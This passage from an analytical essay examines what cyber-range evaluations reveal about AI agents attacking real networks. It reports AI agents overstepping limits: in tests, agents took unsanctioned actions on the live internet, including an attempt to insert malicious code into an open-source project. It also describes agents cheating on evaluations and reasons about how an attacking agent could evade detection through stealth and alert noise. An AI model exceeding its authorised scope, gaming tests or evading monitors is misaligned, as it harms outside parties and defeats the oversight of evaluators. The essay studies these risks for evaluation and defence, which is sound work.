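Suppose such an alert came two hours into each run on Zero Energy. A team that shut out the attacker within three hours of the alert would have stopped even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, with 18 minutes to spare. A team that needed 14 hours, perhaps because the alert arrived in the evening, would have been too late for at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs but would still have stopped at least half of GPT-6 Astra's. The drop in median time from 42.6 to 15.4 hours could therefore determine whether an attack succeeds against defenders, even though it made no difference to the score on an undefended range, where both models succeeded every time.

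The calculation assumes that the agent would behave in the same way if it knew about the monitoring. A careful agent would probably slow down, because adaptation and stealth conflict. An agent learns by trying things, and each attempt might set off an alarm. If every action has a 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance of staying unnoticed through 1,000 actions is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

and through 5,000 actions it is less than 1%. The experiments that got the Astra models through the hardened services might therefore have given them away. An agent could reduce this risk by testing its ideas on a copy of the software on its own machine, much as GPT-6 Astra did with its databases before it touched the target message.

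Counting alerts on an empty range is also misleading. Zero Energy had no real users, so nearly every alert there would have come from the attacker. If the agent causes 5 alerts in a day and the staff can investigate 20, they will find all 5 on the empty range. In a company where ordinary work causes another 995 alerts and the staff pick 20 at random, the chance that they look at any of the agent's is about 10%. Good staff do much better than random, but alert counts are of little use unless the range has realistic background activity.

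Few published results measure any of this. The NCSC has said that Zero Energy provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The closest measurement comes from a third Irregular suite, Atomic Challenges, which has 22 short tasks in three fields. GPT-6 Astra's average success was 100% in both attacks on simulated networks and work on vulnerabilities. In evasion, the third field, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

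GPT-6 Astra never solved two of the 22 tasks. Both must have been evasion tasks, since it always succeeded in the other two fields. Irregular doesn't explain how it scores evasion, and the number of tasks is small. Still, evasion is the only field in which a much stronger model was no better than its predecessor, so progress in breaking into systems may not bring equal progress in avoiding detection.

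A real attack in the autumn of 2026 fits this pattern. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) relays Perplexity's account of an attacker's agent that tried for about two weeks to steal cloud credentials from the AI search company. The agent first probed at low volume, then switched to sweeps that peaked at about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Perplexity's agent product detected the activity in the logs and alerted the security team. Cloud records also showed 3,681 failed attempts over 14 hours to guess file names.

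The agent did adapt in some ways. Its framework stored findings as facts and generated new tasks from them. Perplexity found 37 conclusions in the attacker's files that marked a line of attack as a dead end, and later tasks used 19 of these as starting points for something new. The attacker also switched between some 290 proxy addresses to avoid being blocked, but its sweeps were still easy to see.

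By Perplexity's account, however, its access checks blocked every attempt the agent made, so they would have protected the company even if nobody had read the logs. At two other companies, the same operation found a working credential and an exposed management interface, and got in. Perplexity is describing its own defences and product, and it had an interest in making both look good.

To test whether an agent adapts to defenders, an evaluator has to let the defenders act during the attack. Evaluators could also run stored logs from a range through detection tools afterwards, which takes little effort and would show when each tool would have raised the alarm. But this wouldn't show how the agent would respond if a defender locked an account or disconnected a host.

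## What a range result says about real networks

A model that solves a range has broken into one simulated network. Whether it could compromise a real organisation depends on how likely it is that the attacker gets into the network, that the agent can reach its goal from there if nobody interferes, and that nobody stops it in time.

$$P(\text{compromise}) = p_{\text{access}} \times p_{\text{goal}} \times p_{\text{unstopped}}$$

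Ranges mostly measure $p_{\text{goal}}$. The 23 solves in 23 completed runs put it close to 100% for Zero Energy, but they don't measure the other two factors. Suppose an attacker can get a foothold in 20% of organisations, the agent always finds a way from there to its goal, and defenders react too slowly in 30% of cases. The chance of compromising a given organisation is then 0.2 × 1 × 0.3, or 6%.

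An attacker who doesn't mind which organisation it is has much better odds. With 50 targets and independent outcomes, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.94^{50} \approx 0.95$$

The claim that a model "could compromise a real organisation" may be true of at least one organisation and still be a poor prediction of whether the model could compromise a particular one.

### Getting in

AISI's early ranges start with the attacker already inside the network, and Zero Energy's router error gave the models a similar head start. In a passage Mathur quotes, AISI says a real attacker would still have to use the model's abilities to gain initial access.

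According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four ways: attacks on public-facing applications, attacks on remote-access services, phishing, or misuse of valid accounts. A range can include exposed applications and remote services. It can't easily test phishing without employees to deceive, and an attacker who has already bought or stolen a working login doesn't need the model to get in.

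Real attacks give some evidence about the whole attack sequence. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) relays Anthropic's account of a campaign in which hackers used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in a handful of times per attack, though the model also made up some passwords.

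In November 2026, the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source framework that uses AI to automate stages of an intrusion. According to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*, some intruders using it gained privileged access in under three hours. US officials told The New York Times that they suspected its use in breaches of government systems, but the FBI didn't make that connection in its alert. These cases show that attackers who use AI get into real networks. They are weaker evidence about a model working alone, because in the 2025 campaign people chose the targets and helped, and it is unclear from the reports on ARTEX how much its users did themselves.

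### Size, clutter and cloud services

Zero Energy is small and has no old, half-forgotten systems. Most real networks have more machines to search and more misleading signs, which should slow an agent down. But every forgotten machine is also a possible way in, which can make the network easier to attack.

The lack of cloud services is harder to assess. Many organisations use a cloud identity provider, an outside service that checks their employees' logins. One stolen login may then open email, files and other applications without the attacker moving from host to host. Skill at lateral movement is only part of what an agent would need against these organisations, and some of that skill may be irrelevant.

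Models have some relevant skill. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to look for faults in a staging copy of the institute's cloud platform. They found a previously unknown configuration error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. However, the staff worked alongside the models and were looking for errors to fix, so the exercise doesn't show that a model could carry out a whole attack on a cloud service by itself.

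### Users, defenders and the cost of being noticed

Employees help attackers by reusing passwords and opening attachments, but they also hinder attackers by noticing when something looks wrong. A range without employees lacks both effects.

On most ranges, an agent also faces no penalty for being noticed. If a run fails, the evaluator starts the next on a fresh copy of the network, which is why three runs at 30% each gave a 66% chance of at least one success in the earlier calculation. In a company, staff who notice the first failed attempt may reset the passwords and close the route. If they always did, the attacker's chance would stay at 30% even with two more attempts.

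This matters most to an attacker targeting one particular organisation. An attacker who will accept any victim can move on to another company that hasn't seen the attack before. The agent that failed against Perplexity, for example, was part of an operation that got into two other companies.

### How tests can understate a model

AISI described its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Channel NewsAsia. A larger budget, a better scaffold or human help might improve them. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, although the 2025 campaign suggests that attackers do use models this way.

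A range result can underestimate a model's skill and still overestimate its chance of success against a well-defended company. A bigger budget might raise $p_{\text{goal}}$, but the test would still have no security team, so it wouldn't show how the agent would fare against one.

### The NCSC's assessment

The NCSC published its own view alongside the Zero Energy results. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, called them a significant step up. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he also said they don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today.

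According to Help Net Security, Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. This is a much weaker claim than saying they could compromise any hardened organisation. He based it on the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees as well as on the range, which may be more secure than many live networks. He didn't say how large the share might be.

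He also expected open-weight models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027, since AISI's work suggests they lag by four to six months. That would remove one of the barriers AISI lists, because a developer can't monitor or restrict a model that attackers run on their own computers. Open-weight models may take slightly longer than estimated to catch up on long attacks, since GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged further behind on The Last Ones.

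Most of Haigh's advice to defenders was familiar. He told them to expose fewer systems to the internet, replace those they can't monitor, and prepare to isolate and restore compromised machines. But he also wanted vulnerabilities fixed within hours rather than days, and told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

### Agents and professionals on a live network

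*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison between agents and people on a real network. Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for vulnerabilities in the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets, and five of the subnets were reachable only through the university's private connection. The professionals and agents all received a student account and the list of subnets.

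The professionals worked for up to 10 hours each. Lin and colleagues ran their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, for 16 hours but counted only the first 10. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model hands tasks to other agents that work in parallel, and a separate module checks their findings before submission. One version used only GPT-5, and the other used models from several companies.

Each valid finding earned 1 to 8 points for severity, plus points for technical complexity. The table shows some of the 15 entrants with a score.

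| Entrant | Findings submitted | Valid | Total score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | 11 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 | 13 |
| CyAgent (the Cybench scaffold), GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 | 15 |

Awarding points for complexity makes sense as a measure of skill, but an easy way in is enough for an attacker. If the scores counted only severity, the mixed version of ARTEMIS would still come second, while the best professional would drop to fourth.

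The GPT-5 version, which came seventh, cost the widely quoted $18 an hour. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 Lin and colleagues give for a professional.

Incalmo's result is the most relevant to ranges. The scaffold had succeeded on nearly all of MHBench's networks with Claude Sonnet 4, but on the university's network, with GPT-5, it stalled during early reconnaissance and found nothing. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its rigid task structure. The different model and shorter instructions may have contributed, but the failure still suggests that a scaffold can do very well on a set of ranges and fail completely on a live network.

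ARTEMIS shows the opposite problem, because an evaluator who had tested it only on CTFs would have concluded that it added nothing. On Cybench, a CTF benchmark, GPT-5 scored 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, GPT-5 came seventh with ARTEMIS and last with CyAgent.

The network also shows how old systems can help an attacker. Six of the ten professionals found a vulnerability in a server with a modern web interface. An older server had the same vulnerability, but its encryption was so outdated that their browsers refused to open the page, and they gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS used text commands instead of a browser and got in. Eight of the professionals found a serious weakness behind a graphical interface, but both versions of ARTEMIS missed it because they had no browser. ARTEMIS also reported some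 logins as successful when the server had only sent it back to the login page.

Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed. It found each at least once, so it had the technical skill but hadn't known what to look for. This supports the view that unaided tests understate what a model could do with hints from a human partner.

The university's network had monthly vulnerability scans and strict rules on updates, but every professional still found at least one critical vulnerability that gave system or administrator access. This is evidence for Haigh's suspicion that many real networks are weaker than Zero Energy, although controlling one machine is far less than controlling a whole domain.

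The study has several limits as a test of real attacks:

- It scored separate vulnerabilities, so nobody had to link them into a complete attack. ARTEMIS tended to report a finding and move on, while the best professionals more often used it to go deeper.
- The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked.
- Ten hours is short, since most professional tests last one to two weeks.
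- With ten people and one run per agent, the exact ranking could easily have come out differently.

The models also date from 2025, so the study is weak evidence of how today's best models would rank. It still helps show which kinds of difficulty a live network adds.

### Shortcuts and ingenuity

Before applying a result to real networks, an evaluator has to check that the agent really did what it was scored for. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. Every model AISI checked tried this in some of its cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the share of runs with an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models didn't cheat more often. Most of the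 counted attempts may have achieved nothing, but AISI's automated monitor may have missed others.

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched the records of CAISI, the American institute, for successful cheating. At least 0.3% of the Cybench logs contained a solution a model had obtained by cheating, for example by finding the answer online. On an internal benchmark of published vulnerabilities, the share was at least 4.8%, because models had crashed servers by flooding them with traffic when they were supposed to exploit a particular weakness.

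A shortcut can look ingenious because hacking largely means using systems in ways their builders didn't intend. An agent that finds an unplanned way into a database has left the expected route, and so has one that finds the answer in the scoring software. Two questions help tell such cases apart.

| Shortcut | Would it work on a real organisation? | Is it acceptable in a test? |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a published solution | No, because none exists | No, if the test is meant to measure hacking |
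| Attacking the software that scores the test | No | No |
| Using a builder's configuration error inside the range | Yes, if a real administrator made the same error | Usually |
| Attacking an outside company that supplies the target | Possibly | No, unless that company has agreed |

Zero Energy's router error belongs in the third row. AISI reported it as a fault in the range, not as cheating by the models. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a test is meant to measure and how its builders implemented it. By that definition, the models' use of the error might count as cheating if the test is meant to measure whether they can break in from outside, but hardly if it is meant to measure whether they can overcome hardened services.

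The final score doesn't distinguish these cases, but a reviewer often can by checking the transcript for where each fact the agent used first appeared, as in the check for recall. The agent earned a password if it came from a file on a captured host, but not if it came from a web page or the evaluator's own software, however much skilled work the rest of the transcript contains.

The model's own explanations are less useful. AISI found that models often didn't mention cheating in their written reasoning, and when asked about it afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. AISI therefore has people review the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes. It says that to its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results, though reviewers could have missed some cases.

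### When exploration leaves the test

An agent that doesn't know a network's layout may not know where the network ends. In the invented company, a scan might find a server that belongs to a supplier, and nothing in the reply would show that the server was outside the test. An agent might also know where the boundary is and cross it when every route inside seems closed. That would count as adaptation under the definition used here, which is one reason a high adaptation score isn't always a good result.

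In July 2026, AI agents being tested on cyber ranges took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted two ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project, which a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

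Seventeen of the actions came from 9 of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and two came from 1 of the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The difference is less informative than it looks because one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not escaped from their test environment. It also tested them with the developers' safeguards switched off. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. But agents also behaved this way in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

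The security expert Bruce Schneier says in *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the behaviour was clearly beyond the scope of the assignment but broke no explicit prohibition. The prompts had told the models to imagine they were in a capture-the-flag contest, and AISI can't yet say how far they understood that their targets were real. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models went beyond the intended boundaries in other outside tests.

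If a range's layout is meant to be unknown, giving the agent a list of permitted addresses reveals part of that layout. An evaluator can reduce this problem by permitting a large block of addresses, most of them unused. It is safer to enforce the boundary outside the agent's control, with a network that carries no traffic beyond the range. The agent then needs no list, and the safety of outsiders doesn't depend on whether it follows instructions.

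Live tests can't rely on isolation alone. Lin and colleagues had a person watch every agent throughout and end the run if necessary. They could also shut down the agent's machine or cut its connection. They observed no action outside the agreed scope. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch its July runs in real time, and learned of the problem from a general security alert. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, later said that detection after the fact would not be enough.

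AISI now plans to monitor runs in real time, require a reason for any internet access, and check that each task can be solved by its intended route. It can't make that last check on a range like Zero Energy, which has no intended route. An agent there may face an impossible task, which AISI thinks pushes models towards crossing boundaries, so isolation matters even more. The models had no internet access on Zero Energy, so they lacked tools and information that a real attacker would have, which may have lowered their scores.

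Evaluators can also simulate the outside world to find out whether an agent would leave its scope. AISI did this in September 2026 and found that GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated outside software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models.
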